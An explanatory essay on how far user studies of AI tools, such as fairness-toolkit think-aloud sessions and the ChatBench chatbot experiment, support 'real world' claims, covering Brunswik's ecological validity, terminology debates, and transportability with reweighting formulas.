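# Ecological and external validity in user studies of AI tools: what "real world" can and cannot claim

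## User studies of AI tools and the questions they can answer

A user study, or human-subject evaluation, measures what people do, decide or achieve when they use a tool, rather than how the tool performs alone. Researchers run such studies on chatbots, coding assistants, diagnostic aids and the software data scientists use to build and check models. Buyers, regulators and developers use the results to make a readiness judgement, a decision that a tool is fit to adopt, buy, clear or recommend for a stated use. The people, tasks and conditions in a study almost never match the setting of use exactly, and authors often obscure the difference with the phrase "real world".

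In a hypothetical study, a data scientist spends an hour testing a fairness toolkit, a software library that measures whether a model treats groups of people differently and offers ways to reduce the difference. The data scientist uses a public dataset and works in a notebook, a document that combines code, its output and written notes, while a researcher watches over a video call. By the end, the code runs and the data scientist remarks that the toolkit looks useful. The researchers describe the task as "real world" in their paper. What can a bank manager conclude from the paper when choosing a toolkit for a team that builds credit models?

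In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) asked industry practitioners to build a model that would help Portuguese secondary schools decide which pupils needed extra tutoring, using a public dataset of about 650 pupils. Participants spent 30 to 60 minutes on the data. In a 60-minute interview, they then explored two toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and tried to apply one of them. All had met fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit. Forty-one people answered the recruitment message and eleven finished. The paper describes the task as "realistic" and the dataset as "real-world". Both descriptions are partly justified, because the pupils and their grades were real, but no school planned to use the model, and each participant worked without colleagues.

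### Why researchers study people at all

A developer can run software on thousands of test cases overnight, but *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) shows why recruiting people can be worth the expense. The study used 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models, to measure how well GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b did alone, how well people did alone, and how well people did when they could chat with one of the models. The main study recruited 650 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and paid a bonus of ten cents for each correct answer.

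The table gives the percentage of correct answers when participants could go straight to the chatbot. "Model alone" means the researchers pasted in the whole question and let the model reply freely. The two "person alone" columns differ because the researchers used different participants for each model.

| Subject | Person alone | GPT-4o alone | Person with GPT-4o | Person alone | Llama alone | Person with Llama |
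|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78 | 99 | 92 | 81 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school maths | 41 | 85 | 70 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | 28 | 73 | 52 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Conceptual physics | 55 | 97 | 84 | 46 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 73 | 72 | 79 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

GPT-4o helped people a great deal in mathematics and physics, but people using it did clearly worse than the model alone. With Llama there was no such drop. On their own, the two models differed by an average of 25 percentage points. When people used the models, the gap shrank to 9 points, and to 5 in a second condition where participants first tried each question unaided. That could change a buyer's choice, since a small model that runs on a phone may be good enough if people get nearly the same results from it. Chang and colleagues also could not recover the accuracy of people and models together from their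 separate accuracies. A linear model that used both the person-alone and the model-alone accuracy on a question reached a correlation of only 0.55 to 0.63 with the joint accuracy.

The conversations explain much of this. Only 34% of them went the way a benchmark assumes, with the person restating the question almost exactly, the model answering and the person submitting that answer. The researchers also looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o alone had got the same question right 50 times out of 50. The model had given the person the correct answer in only 36% of these. Often the person had asked a related but vaguer question or left out a number that the problem needed. The chatbot also led participants who had first answered without help to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

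Some of the divergence comes from the study's rules. Chang and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, reasoning that someone with their own question has nothing to paste, and this must have pushed the 34% down. Both models also date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026. A newer model might ask for the missing number, so the size of the gaps may well have changed. But a test of the model alone still includes no person who could leave the number out.

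Simulating users costs less than recruiting people, and it works up to a point. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested language models that play the user in mathematics tutoring and document writing, against 909 conversations with real people. The simulators' results correlated with human judgements at 0.61, and at 0.77 once each simulator had a profile of a user's knowledge and writing style, for less than 3% of the cost of human evaluation. Chang and colleagues found that their simulator greatly overestimated how well people would do because it failed to make human mistakes, and they had to train it on real conversations to fix this.

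### The main designs

Deng and colleagues used think-aloud sessions, in which participants say what they are thinking while they work. The researcher learns where people get stuck and what they believe the tool is doing, which a score would not show. But the sample is small, and the situation is rather odd, since few people narrate their work to a stranger.

A controlled experiment assigns people at random to different conditions and compares the results. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people each use one of six language models for three short tasks after reading a page that described the model accurately, as a better model, or as a worse one. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random, they could attribute differences between the groups to the description.

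A simulated case gives participants an invented or archived problem and asks them to handle it as they would a live one. This is convenient because the researchers can know the right answer. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a dashboard called FairAware that shows non-specialists whether a job-matching system treats groups unequally. They generated 10,000 fictional candidates, planted biases by age, gender and language fluency, and asked 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers to find the group that fared worst. The answers would have been harder to score with real candidates. However, as the paper acknowledges, the participants' answers had no real consequences.

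Field studies take place where people do their own work. Some involve only observation. In *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks*, Huang, Ravi and colleagues (2025) watched 20 scientists do their day-to-day tasks in the same sort of notebook as the data scientist's, but with no exercise set by a researcher. A field experiment adds random assignment. The bank could randomly choose which teams receive the fairness toolkit, then compare the models that the teams deploy. This design is the closest to the manager's question, but it is hard to keep the groups separate. A team with the toolkit can pass its code to a team without it, which shrinks the difference that the experiment is meant to detect.

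Usage logs record clicks, searches and time spent, and they are easy to collect from very large numbers of people. They don't record why someone clicked, so a curious person and a confused one can produce the same log. Verheyden and colleagues logged how often participants opened explanations in FairAware and found no correlation with how well they understood it.

### Internal, construct and external validity

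Methodologists group the ways a study can mislead by the kind of validity they threaten, following a scheme by William Shadish, Thomas Cook and Donald Campbell. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies this scheme to trials of AI tools.

A study of a tool has internal validity if it shows that the tool caused the difference observed. Suppose the data scientist in the notebook ends with a model that treats boys and girls more equally than the one built before the session. The toolkit may have caused the change, but so may an extra hour with the data or the presence of a researcher who had just been asking about fairness. Separating these causes would require a comparison group that spent the same hour with the data and was asked the same questions, but did not have the toolkit. Deng and colleagues had no such group and did not need one, because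 they wanted to know how practitioners use toolkits. Their kind of study does not measure the toolkit's effect.

Construct validity is whether a study's measures and conditions represent what they are said to represent. The notebook study is weak in this respect if it counts the data scientist's remark that the toolkit looks useful as evidence that the toolkit helps. An experiment by Morabito and colleagues gives good reason to doubt that inference. Before using their model, people who had read an inflated description of it rated it more highly than people who had read a deflated one, and the difference shrank but remained after three tasks. The quality of the finished work depended on which model people used and was unaffected by the description. Whether the model had met people's expectations and how confident they had become predicted changes in their ratings, but how well they had done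 on the tasks did not.

Self-reported understanding is little better as a measure. Verheyden and colleagues asked participants how well they understood FairAware and also tested them on it. Felt understanding correlated at only 0.26 with tested understanding, but at 0.51 with prior familiarity with fairness metrics. Forty-two of the 70 participants correctly named the group that fared worst. Time on the task predicted who answered correctly, but neither felt nor tested understanding did. It seems that people could read the worst score off the screen without grasping what it measured, so even a correct answer is doubtful evidence of the comprehension they would need to choose between two metrics that disagree.

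External validity is whether a finding holds for people, tasks, tools, measures or settings other than those studied. The notebook study involves a newcomer to the toolkit, working alone on school records, while the bank has a team, credit data and, after the first month, no newcomers. These differences matter more for some findings than for others, so external validity has to be judged for each finding separately. Most of the participants whom Deng and colleagues watched pasted code straight from the toolkits' tutorials. The one-hour limit may have encouraged this, but participants said that they would do the same at work, where time is also short. In a separate survey, 14 of the 24 practitioners who answered the question agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution. These answers are only people's predictions about themselves, but they make it more likely that the copying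 would also happen at the bank. A finding about which of the two toolkits a newcomer finds easier in the first half-hour would apply much less widely.

Strength in one kind of validity does not make up for weakness in another. *Principles and Guidelines* describes a well-identified effect on a badly chosen measure as "a credible answer to the wrong question". Ecological validity commonly means how far a study's conditions and findings correspond to a stated setting of use, though researchers dispute the term's meaning.

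### Usability, efficacy and effectiveness

How much this matters depends on what a study claims. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviews how researchers evaluate toolkits, templates and procedures for finding and reducing ethical problems in AI systems. It distinguishes three claims that readers easily confuse. Usability is whether people can operate the tool, efficacy is whether it can produce its intended outcome under favourable conditions, and effectiveness is whether it does so in ordinary use.

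The last two terms come from medicine and public health, where *Tempering implementation optimism*, an article on implementation research, summarizes them as "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?" *Efficacy, effectiveness, and behavior change trials in exercise research* treats the two as ends of a continuum. Few studies sit wholly at one end. The paper also explains that efficacy concerns people who actually receive the treatment, while effectiveness concerns everyone offered it, a difference that matters a good deal for software. Suppose a fairness toolkit halves the gap in loan approvals between men and women wherever a team uses it, and five of a bank's twenty teams do. If every team's gap was the same to begin with, the average gap across the bank falls by an eighth. Participants in a notebook study can't decline the toolkit in this way, because the researcher has asked them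 to try it.

Berman and colleagues discuss a case much like the notebook session, in which participants follow an interactive tutorial and explore a dataset with a software toolkit. This may be an adequate test of usability, because participants have the same kind of computer as at work, perhaps a familiar dataset, and the same documentation as any new user. If most of them get the toolkit running, most people like them probably will too. But the session is weak evidence of effectiveness, because it leaves out nearly everything that has to happen after the script works to make a system fairer. Somebody has to give the data scientist time for the analysis, colleagues have to accept the result, and someone with authority has to change the model or hold back its release. Ten of the eleven participants in the study by Deng and colleagues said that their workplaces would adopt a toolkit only if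 it fitted easily into their existing workflow. This finding identifies one obstacle for a manager, but does not show what happens after the team overcomes it.

The session could provide some evidence of efficacy if the researchers measured the fairness of the finished models and had a comparison group. Without both, the failures in the session are more informative than the successes. Nine of the eleven participants considered sex a sensitive feature, and seven of those nine tried to make their model fair by removing or ignoring such features. This is a known mistake because other columns can carry the same information, and the disparity may even grow. None of the seven considered this possibility. Seven participants had set out to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting pupils into categories because the toolkits supported that better.

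The participants had an hour set aside for fairness and no competing deadline, which is more than many teams can count on. A team at work might still do better if a colleague knew about the mistake or if the team had a second week to discover it. Because practitioners went wrong even under fairly easy conditions, a manager can learn from the study what to guard against. The fact that they got the code to run shows mainly that the code runs. These findings are reason enough for the bank to let its team try the toolkit, with someone checking what happens to the sensitive columns, but they would be a poor basis for telling a regulator that the bank's lending had become fairer.

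## What researchers mean by ecological validity

The psychologist Egon Brunswik, who studied how people judge things they can't observe directly, introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s for the correlation between a cue and the property it helps to predict. Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage (2004), in *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition*, give the example of a judge deciding whether to release a defendant on bail. The judge can't see whether the defendant will abscond and has to rely on imperfect cues, such as the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's ties to the community. In Brunswik's sense, the ecological validity of each cue is its correlation with absconding across the cases the judge meets.

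### A cue and what it predicts

The same arithmetic works for an AI tool. Suppose a lawyer puts 100 hard questions to a chatbot, which gets half of them right. It words 50 of its answers confidently, and 40 of those are right. It hedges in the other 50, and 10 of those are right. Since half the answers are confident and half are right, the correlation between confident wording and correctness is simply the difference between the two success rates, 0.8 minus 0.2, or 0.6. For this lawyer, with these questions, a confident tone is a fairly good cue. (When several cues overlap, researchers may instead use a cue's weight in a regression, which measures what it adds to the others.)

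How much people rely on a cue may not match how valid it is. In the study by Deng and colleagues, the practitioners who dropped sensitive columns were in effect treating a missing column as a sign of a fair model, even though it is a poor sign of one.

A survey in Brunswik (1956), *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, shows how much a cue's validity depends on which situations are sampled. Over four weeks, an experimenter repeatedly stopped a university student during her daily routine, asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at, and then measured the object and its distance. Brunswik analysed 93 situations in which the object lay square to her line of sight. Across these, the size of the image on her retina correlated at 0.70 with the size of the object, both on a logarithmic scale. When he left out objects smaller than 10 centimetres,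 the correlation across the remaining 59 situations was 0.14.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so retinal size accounted for about half of the variation in object size in the full set and about 2% among the larger objects. The eye cannot focus on anything much nearer than 25 centimetres, so very small objects never cast large images. Among larger objects, image size depends heavily on distance. A 20-centimetre book half a metre away casts an image as tall as that of a ten-metre house at 25 metres. Retinal size is therefore a good cue to object size or an almost useless one, depending on which situations the calculation includes.

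### Sampling situations as well as people

Because of this dependence, Brunswik wanted researchers to sample situations as carefully as they sample people, a method he called representative design. The researcher first decides which situations the finding should cover and then draws a sample of them, as the experimenter did by interrupting the student's day. In *Representative Design*, an essay defending the method, Hammond (1998) states its underlying rule that researchers may generalise only to the kinds of circumstances or objects they have sampled. Ecological validity in the original sense is a property of a cue rather than of a study, so a study can represent a person's environment very well even if every cue in that environment is weak.

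Brunswik accused psychologists of a double standard because they took care to recruit enough participants but generalised from the few things those participants judged. In one study from 1927, 274 people judged the intelligence of only 12 children. He complained of "a pitifully small ecological N" in such work, where N is the usual symbol for sample size. His own survey had the opposite weakness, since every situation came from one student's life.

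User studies of AI tools often repeat the imbalance he complained about. Deng and colleagues observed eleven practitioners working on one prediction task with one dataset of credit records. Another hundred practitioners would have made the findings about people more secure, but would not have shown whether those findings hold for other datasets or tasks. Chang and colleagues did better by using hundreds of questions, but these represent exams rather than what people normally ask a chatbot.

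Representative design also conflicts with the way most experimenters work. To find out whether a chatbot's tone sways lawyers, a researcher would probably prepare 25 answers of each kind: confident and right, confident and wrong, hedged and right, hedged and wrong. Tone and correctness are then uncorrelated. A lawyer who trusts confident answers and doubts hedged ones would judge 80 answers out of 100 correctly at work, but only 50 in the experiment. The researcher might conclude that lawyers are gullible, even though this lawyer has learned to use a cue that is informative at work but not in the experiment.

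The balanced design is still useful because it shows whether tone has an effect of its own. This is hard to tell at work, where the confident answers are mostly also the right ones. Brunswik preferred to keep the natural mixture and separate the variables statistically afterwards, but that requires many answers when only ten in every hundred are both confident and wrong.

Brunswik admitted that full representative design was "a formidable task in practice", and many experimental psychologists thought it impossible. Others told Hammond that they had no wish to generalise beyond the laboratory, an objection he found harder to answer. He expected recordings to ease the practical difficulty, since researchers could replay real radar tapes to weather forecasters. The difficulty is smaller still for AI tools, because a company that logs what its employees ask a chatbot already has a population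 of situations. It could draw test questions from the log at random, if it could do so without violating their privacy.

Sampling still requires a view of which features of a situation matter. Hammond gives the example of rat experiments, where nobody can draw a sensible sample of mazes without some theory of mazes. The bank manager choosing a fairness toolkit similarly needs a theory of whether the data, the deadline or the team's authority determines what happens to a model.

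### How the term came to mean resemblance

Most researchers today use "ecological validity" in a different sense, to describe whether experimental findings generalise to the world outside the laboratory. Kihlstrom (2021), in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, traces this use, which became popular in the 1970s, to the psychologist Martin Orne. At a conference in 1978, the cognitive psychologist Ulric Neisser complained that memory researchers worked with materials, such as lists of unrelated words, that had few counterparts in daily life. Mahzarin Banaji and Robert Crowder answered him in "The bankruptcy of everyday memory" (1989). Kvavilashvili and Ellis (2004), in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, review almost twenty years of this debate and observe that even some of the researchers involved never clearly defined the term.

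In 1977 Urie Bronfenbrenner, who studied child development, defined a study as ecologically valid to the extent that the participants' environment has the properties the researcher supposes it to have. This definition doesn't itself require the environment to resemble everyday life. An unfamiliar laboratory is a good place to study how children react to a strange situation, but a bad place to study how they behave at home. Likewise, a researcher studying a newcomer's first hour with a toolkit may need only to give a newcomer the toolkit for an hour, without making the setting more lifelike.

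Hammond considered the newer usage a corruption. He thought psychologists had taken Brunswik's name for the relation between a cue and a property, applied it to the problem that representative design was meant to solve, and lost the rigour of both ideas. Brunswik's method requires researchers to define the conditions of interest, whereas claiming to have captured the "real world", which Hammond calls "an absurd concept", does not define them. He also found it ironic that psychologists, having dismissed representative design, were now demanding it under the wrong name.

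Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020) take up his complaint in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*. They found researchers applying the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and even data, seldom with a definition. Many of these researchers seem to rate studies by how natural and complex they look, but Holleman and colleagues doubt that either quality means much unless researchers specify it. They recall an 1899 dispute over Edward Thorndike's experiments, in which hungry cats learned to escape from boxes. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had identified nothing wrong with the boxes and "simply names them unnatural".

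In a more recent study of two people baking a cake together, the partners seldom looked at each other, and the researchers warned that they could not generalise about how much people look at a partner in "any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues think this makes real-world interactions sound like a single kind of thing. They would rather have researchers describe attention while baking, in a waiting room and at a garage sale, and only then ask what these have in common. They argue that if researchers specified the context in this way, the terms "ecological validity" and "real world" would both become superfluous.

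This criticism is not very strong as a complaint about vocabulary. Schmuckler (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Ecological Validity*, replies that ideas evolve and that departing from Brunswik's usage is not in itself a fault. The complaint about unspecified contexts is much harder to answer, because nobody can check a claim that a study is ecologically valid if the author doesn't name a setting.

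### Context, stimuli and response

In 2001, Mark Schmuckler proposed judging a study's ecological validity separately on its setting, its stimuli (whatever participants see and hear) and the response that the researcher records. His encyclopedia entry gives the example of childhood aggression, where a researcher might observe free play in a school yard (the setting), the exchanges that lead up to a fight (the stimuli) and the blow itself (the response). A study can do well on one dimension and badly on another. How much each dimension matters depends on the researcher's theory.

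Liao and Xiao (2023), in *Rethinking Model Evaluation as Narrowing the Socio-Technical Gap*, apply the scheme to the evaluation of AI models, including evaluations in which no users take part. When people rate a model's answers, a realistic context requires raters who know the intended use and keep it in mind. A realistic response requires researchers to ask about qualities that matter in that use. Realistic stimuli are test items that cover what users would encounter. The scheme also applies to automatic benchmarks, where the designer chooses tasks that reflect the use and a score that reflects what people need from it.

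By these standards, the study by Chang and colleagues is mixed. Participants held real conversations with real chatbots, but the questions were not their own, and the ban on pasting affected their response. The ban bears directly on the finding that people often rephrased questions badly, but much less on how well they judged the answers they received, a difference that calling the study "fairly realistic" would obscure.

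Liao and Xiao cite the social psychologist Joseph McGrath, who warned that realism can conflict with precise measurement and with generalising to other contexts. They also describe three levels of methods for evaluating explanations of AI decisions, which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed in 2017. At the top level, people do their real task with the finished application. At the middle level, people do a simplified task, such as rating an explanation's quality. At the bottom level, a formula replaces people. Each step down saves money but requires a further assumption about what the cheaper measure represents.

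### The proposal to drop the term

Schmuckler's dimensions describe how a study was done. They do not establish whether its result holds elsewhere, but authors use "ecological validity" for both meanings. Timothy Beechey, a hearing scientist, objected to this double use in 2022. Pinson, Janowski and Gross (2025) build on his argument in *Reasons to Replace Term Ecological Validity* and want engineers to replace the term with others.

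Beechey defines mundane realism as the similarity between a study's conditions and the everyday conditions that participants experience. Psychological realism is the similarity between the mental states or processes that a study's task evokes and those that occur in comparable tasks outside the laboratory. A study can have one kind of realism without the other. For example, a participant in a flight simulator with a perfect replica of the cockpit may still feel no fear of crashing. Both kinds of realism are properties of a study's method, whereas external validity is a property of its results.

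In November 2024, Pinson and colleagues searched the publications of the IEEE, a large professional body for engineers, to show how poorly the current term works. They found 118 papers with "ecological validity" in the title or abstract and sorted them by how the authors used the term.

| Use of "ecological validity" | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only in the title or abstract | 44 |
| In the body of the paper, undefined | 37 |
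| Defined as mundane realism | 15 |
| Defined as external validity | 11 |
| Defined roughly as Brunswik did | 4 |
| Defined as psychological realism | 2 |
| Defined as a mixture of realism and validity | 5 |

Of the 118 papers, 81 did not define the term, although all of them used it in the title or abstract. The lower rows are less certain because many definitions were poorly worded, and Pinson and colleagues had to guess what some authors meant.

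Pinson and colleagues worry mainly that a term covering both realism and validity encourages readers to infer one from the other. If "ecologically valid" means both that a study resembles everyday life and that its findings hold there, an author who shows the resemblance can appear to have shown that the findings hold too. To show that they hold, researchers would need data from everyday life to compare with the laboratory data. Such data are often missing, and collecting them can change what people do. Without a comparison, Pinson and colleagues think authors should present external validity as a theory and explain why they find it plausible.

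Memory research provides good evidence that a study can be unrealistic and still valid. In the 1880s Hermann Ebbinghaus found that people relearn a forgotten list of nonsense syllables in fewer repetitions than they first needed. Such lists are very unlike what people learn in everyday life, but a century later other researchers found the same saving for the forgotten names of celebrities. Kvavilashvili and Ellis give a second example from 1897, when Adolf Jost spread 24 repetitions of a list over either three days or twelve. Recall was three times better with the longer spacing. Researchers later found the same advantage of spaced practice in school spelling lessons and among postal workers learning to type postcodes.

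Lifelike studies can also mislead. Some researchers have tested people's memory for future tasks by asking them to post a card or make a phone call on a certain date. These tasks are very natural, but the researcher can't tell whether someone who failed to call forgot or didn't bother, or whether someone who did call had written a reminder. Kvavilashvili and Ellis conclude that a natural task adds little to a study if its design leaves the results in doubt.

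Realism can still help, and hearing researchers have begun to test how much. *Acoustic Realism of Clinical Speech-in-Noise Testing* (2025), which concerns tests of how well people follow speech against background noise, separates realism from external validity much as Beechey does. *Matching laboratory and real-world listening environments with ecological momentary assessment* (2026) uses short, repeated surveys of people's listening in daily life. It tests whether realism helps and reports that matching laboratory conditions to everyday ones improves the prediction of speech perception.

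### The case for keeping it

One difficulty with Pinson and colleagues' proposal is that engineers would have to learn a term that almost none of them seem to use. By the paper's own count, the full text of IEEE publications contained "ecological validity" in 1,625 cases and "mundane realism" in 16. Engineers could presumably learn to define the old term with about the same effort.

Kihlstrom defends the old term by arguing that its two meanings are connected, because the validity of the cues in an experiment determines the validity of the experiment. This is true of the lawyer and the chatbot, since the lawyer's habits should serve about equally well in the experiment and at work if tone predicts correctness equally well in both. But the argument doesn't cover everything that matters in a study of a tool. Whether a fairness toolkit changes a bank's lending depends partly on who has the authority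 to hold back a model, and cues in the notebook can't provide that.

Judging studies by resemblance also has a practical defence. *Virtual reality*, an article on methods for the language sciences, concedes that a study's ecological validity often remains an assumption, because researchers who could run the test in the everyday setting wouldn't need the laboratory. It recommends listing the central attributes of the everyday situation and checking that the experiment has them. For conversation, these include a speaker, at least one listener, and gestures and facial expressions as well as words. The list doesn't prove that the findings will hold outside the laboratory, but critics can dispute specific items on it.

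The best argument for keeping the term comes from research on building and evaluating new tools, where Larsen, Lukyanenko and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from external validity in *Validity in Design Science*. They say a claim about a tool has ecological validity to the extent that an evaluation supports it in a setting like the one the tool is for, and external validity to the extent that evaluations support it in more than one setting. A setting includes the people and organisation as well as the software. Their example is an app for teaching people about money, which its designers developed and tested with users in Cambodia. This evaluation gave claims about the app ecological validity because Cambodia was the intended setting. The designers later adapted the app for Nepal, where its success added external validity.

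The distinction is useful because a buyer usually has one setting in mind. A tool that has succeeded in six countries may still fail in a seventh, and a buyer there would reasonably give more weight to one local trial than to another trial abroad. External validity, in its usual broad sense, covers both kinds of evidence and hides this difference. The definition also partly answers Beechey's objection. It attaches validity to a claim that depends on a successful evaluation, so a lifelike trial in which the tool fails does not support the claim.

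The definition can be applied only if authors say where their tool should work, and few do. Larsen and colleagues examined a sample of design-science papers and found claims about context in only 14% of them. They suspect that some of the other authors had the evidence for such a claim but didn't make it.

### Two descriptions of the notebook study

Suppose the researchers who watched a data scientist try a fairness toolkit for an hour have to describe their study without the words "real world". If they follow Pinson and colleagues, they will make separate statements about method and result. Under mundane realism, they can list the real pupil records and ordinary documentation as realistic, and the lone participant, the watching researcher and the model that no school would use as unrealistic. Psychological realism is harder to assess. A participant who knows that no pupil will lose a tutor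 may think less carefully than a colleague at the bank who has to defend refusing a loan, but being watched may make the participant think more carefully.

Under external validity, the researchers would discuss each finding separately. They would give a reason to expect practitioners to copy tutorial code at work too, but would have none for expecting fairer lending. The manager would find this report much more useful than one that calls the task realistic. The new terms don't guarantee a useful report, though, since an author who writes only that "the study has high mundane realism" tells the reader as little as one who writes only that "the study is ecologically valid."

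If the researchers keep the old term and follow Larsen and colleagues, they must first identify the setting the toolkit is for. Suppose it is for a newcomer who tries out software alone before recommending it to colleagues. The session then closely matches that setting, and a claim that newcomers can get the toolkit running has good ecological validity. If the toolkit is for a credit team that must agree on a model and release it, the same session provides little relevant evidence. Repeating the session with hospital records would increase the external validity of the claim about newcomers but would not make the evidence more relevant to the credit team.

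## How a study result carries over to other people and settings

Suppose a bank picks 200 of its 4,000 analysts at random and has them use an AI tool for a month. Generalisability concerns whether the result holds for all 4,000, the population from which the bank drew its sample. Because the bank chose the 200 at random, it can infer how all 4,000 would have done that month, within a calculable margin of error. Transportability concerns whether the result holds for a different population or setting, such as the analysts at another bank, and under what assumptions. Random selection at the first bank does not justify the same inference about the second, even if more analysts take part.

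Random sampling is easy to confuse with random assignment. If the bank tosses a coin to decide which of the 200 analysts get the tool, it learns whether the tool made the difference among those 200, which concerns internal validity. User studies of AI tools often assign people at random but seldom sample them at random. The paid volunteers in the study by Chang and colleagues do not clearly represent any particular larger population, and neither do the practitioners in the study by Deng and colleagues. Anyone who applies such a result at work is therefore transporting it, even if they think they are generalising.

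### What can differ

Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, compare a cause to a lit match, which starts a forest fire only if the leaves are dry, there is oxygen and no rain puts the flame out. Most causes depend on other conditions, and the people who discover an effect rarely know all of them. In the late 1990s, Judah Folkman's team in Boston reported that the drug Endostatin shrank tumours by limiting their blood supply. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with doses shipped from Folkman's laboratory. His team had not known which details of the procedure mattered, and the others succeeded only after travelling to the laboratory to learn how to make, store and handle the drug, and exactly where and how deep to inject it.

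Shadish and colleagues note that a causal relationship can vary with people, treatments, outcomes, places and times. A treatment is whatever a study tests, which here is access to the tool. The table shows how a hypothetical study might differ on each dimension from the setting where the tool is used.

| What can differ | In the study | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| People | Mostly new to the work | Mostly experienced |
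| Treatment | One version of the tool, with a researcher on hand | Whichever version the supplier is running, with a help page |
| Outcome | Minutes until the participant submits an answer | Hours until a colleague approves the report |
| Setting | One person working alone | A team with a reviewer and a deadline |
| Time | One month in 2025 | 2027 onwards |

Changes in the treatment are easy to miss with software because a supplier can replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name. Time poses a different problem because researchers can't sample from the future. The political scientist Kevin Munger, who counts time as a dimension of external validity, argues in *Knowledge Decays* (2019) that findings can go out of date when the thing studied changes fast. His example was the internet, and AI models probably change even faster.

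*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends treating a single study as evidence about one specific configuration rather than about AI in general. This is sound advice for authors, but a buyer's configuration is almost never the one that researchers studied. To use the result, the buyer has to work out which differences between the two configurations change the effect and by how much.

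### Adjusting for a different mix of people

The simplest difference to handle is the mix of people. Imagine a tool that cuts novices' task time by 30% but increases experts' by 10%. In a study where 80% of participants are novices and the rest are experts, the average saving is 0.8 × 30% minus 0.2 × 10%, or 22%. In a workplace where 25% of the staff are novices, the expected saving is 0.25 × 30% minus 0.75 × 10%, which is zero, even though the tool affects each group just as it did in the study.

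The general formula is

$$E_{\text{target}} = \sum_g e_g \, w_g$$

where $e_g$ is the effect that researchers measured in group $g$, $w_g$ is that group's share of the target population, and the sum covers all the groups. Statisticians call this reweighting, because it keeps the study's result for each group and replaces the study's shares with the target's. The manager needs the results for novices and experts separately, plus a count of the bank's own staff. The 22% average alone would be no help.

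The shares also have to suit the quantity the manager cares about. Weighting by headcount works if everyone takes equally long without the tool. But suppose that, without it, one novice takes 20 hours on a task and three experts take 10 hours each. If the tool cuts the team's total from 50 hours to 47, the team saves 6%, even though the average of the four people's percentage savings is still zero. A manager who wants to save hours should weight each group by its share of the hours spent without the tool.

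Reweighting assumes that every group in the target also appears in the study, and that no unmeasured difference between the study and the target changes the effect within a group. In the example, novices at the workplace must gain as much as novices in the study did.

### When a result can be transported

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, show that whether reweighting works depends on the variable used to group people. They imagine applying the result of a randomised trial in Los Angeles to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, reweighting by age gives the right answer. But suppose the researchers recorded only language proficiency, which varies with age but does not itself affect the outcome. New Yorkers might score differently because they are older, or because they acquire language skills at a younger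 age. If the two cities have the same mix of ages and New Yorkers only learn earlier, the Los Angeles average applies to New York unchanged, and reweighting by proficiency would make it wrong.

The same thing can happen with job titles. Suppose the researchers testing the tool recorded titles instead of experience, and that 90% of the study's junior staff and 40% of its senior staff are novices. The average time saving is then 26% for juniors and 6% for seniors, and because 80% of participants are junior, the overall average is again 22%. Another company might also have 80% novices but promote people sooner, so that half its staff are senior. Reweighting by title predicts a saving of 16% there, although the true figure is still 22%. A third company might match the study's mix of titles but promote so slowly that only 25% of its staff are novices. Reweighting by title would still predict 22%,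 but the company would save no time.

Transportability is whether a result carries over to another population. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that it is a causal question and not just a statistical one, because the right formula for adjusting the result depends on why the two populations differ. Their method starts with a diagram in which an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it affects. The analyst then adds a square pointing at every variable that might arise differently in the two populations. For example, if a study of how an AI tool affects the time taken on a task recruited people differently from the workplace, a square would point at experience. If the analyst draws no square pointing at time taken, they are assuming that experience and the tool affect it in the same way in both places.

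By their definition, an effect is transportable if the study's data and observation of the target together determine a single value for the effect in the target, whatever the details that the diagram leaves open. The analyst tries to rewrite the formula for the effect so that everything that may differ between the populations can be measured in the target without an experiment. If no rewriting achieves this, the result cannot be transported without further assumptions. If squares point at every variable, the analyst has to learn the effect from the target alone.

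Some groupings need different weights because the tool itself changes who belongs to which group. Suppose the outcome is accuracy, and users are grouped by whether they check the tool's answers. In the study, 80% of users check and get 90% of answers right, while the rest get 60% right, for 84% overall. At the workplace, 90% of people checked their work before the tool arrived, but only 30% check what the tool produces. Weighting by the old habit predicts 87% accuracy, and weighting by the new one predicts 69%. In such cases, Pearl and Bareinboim weight by the shares among people in the target setting who are already using the treatment, so a manager would have to watch some of the staff use the tool first. The calculation also assumes that checking itself causes the improvement in accuracy. If careful people both check more and ask better questions, the prediction will be wrong.

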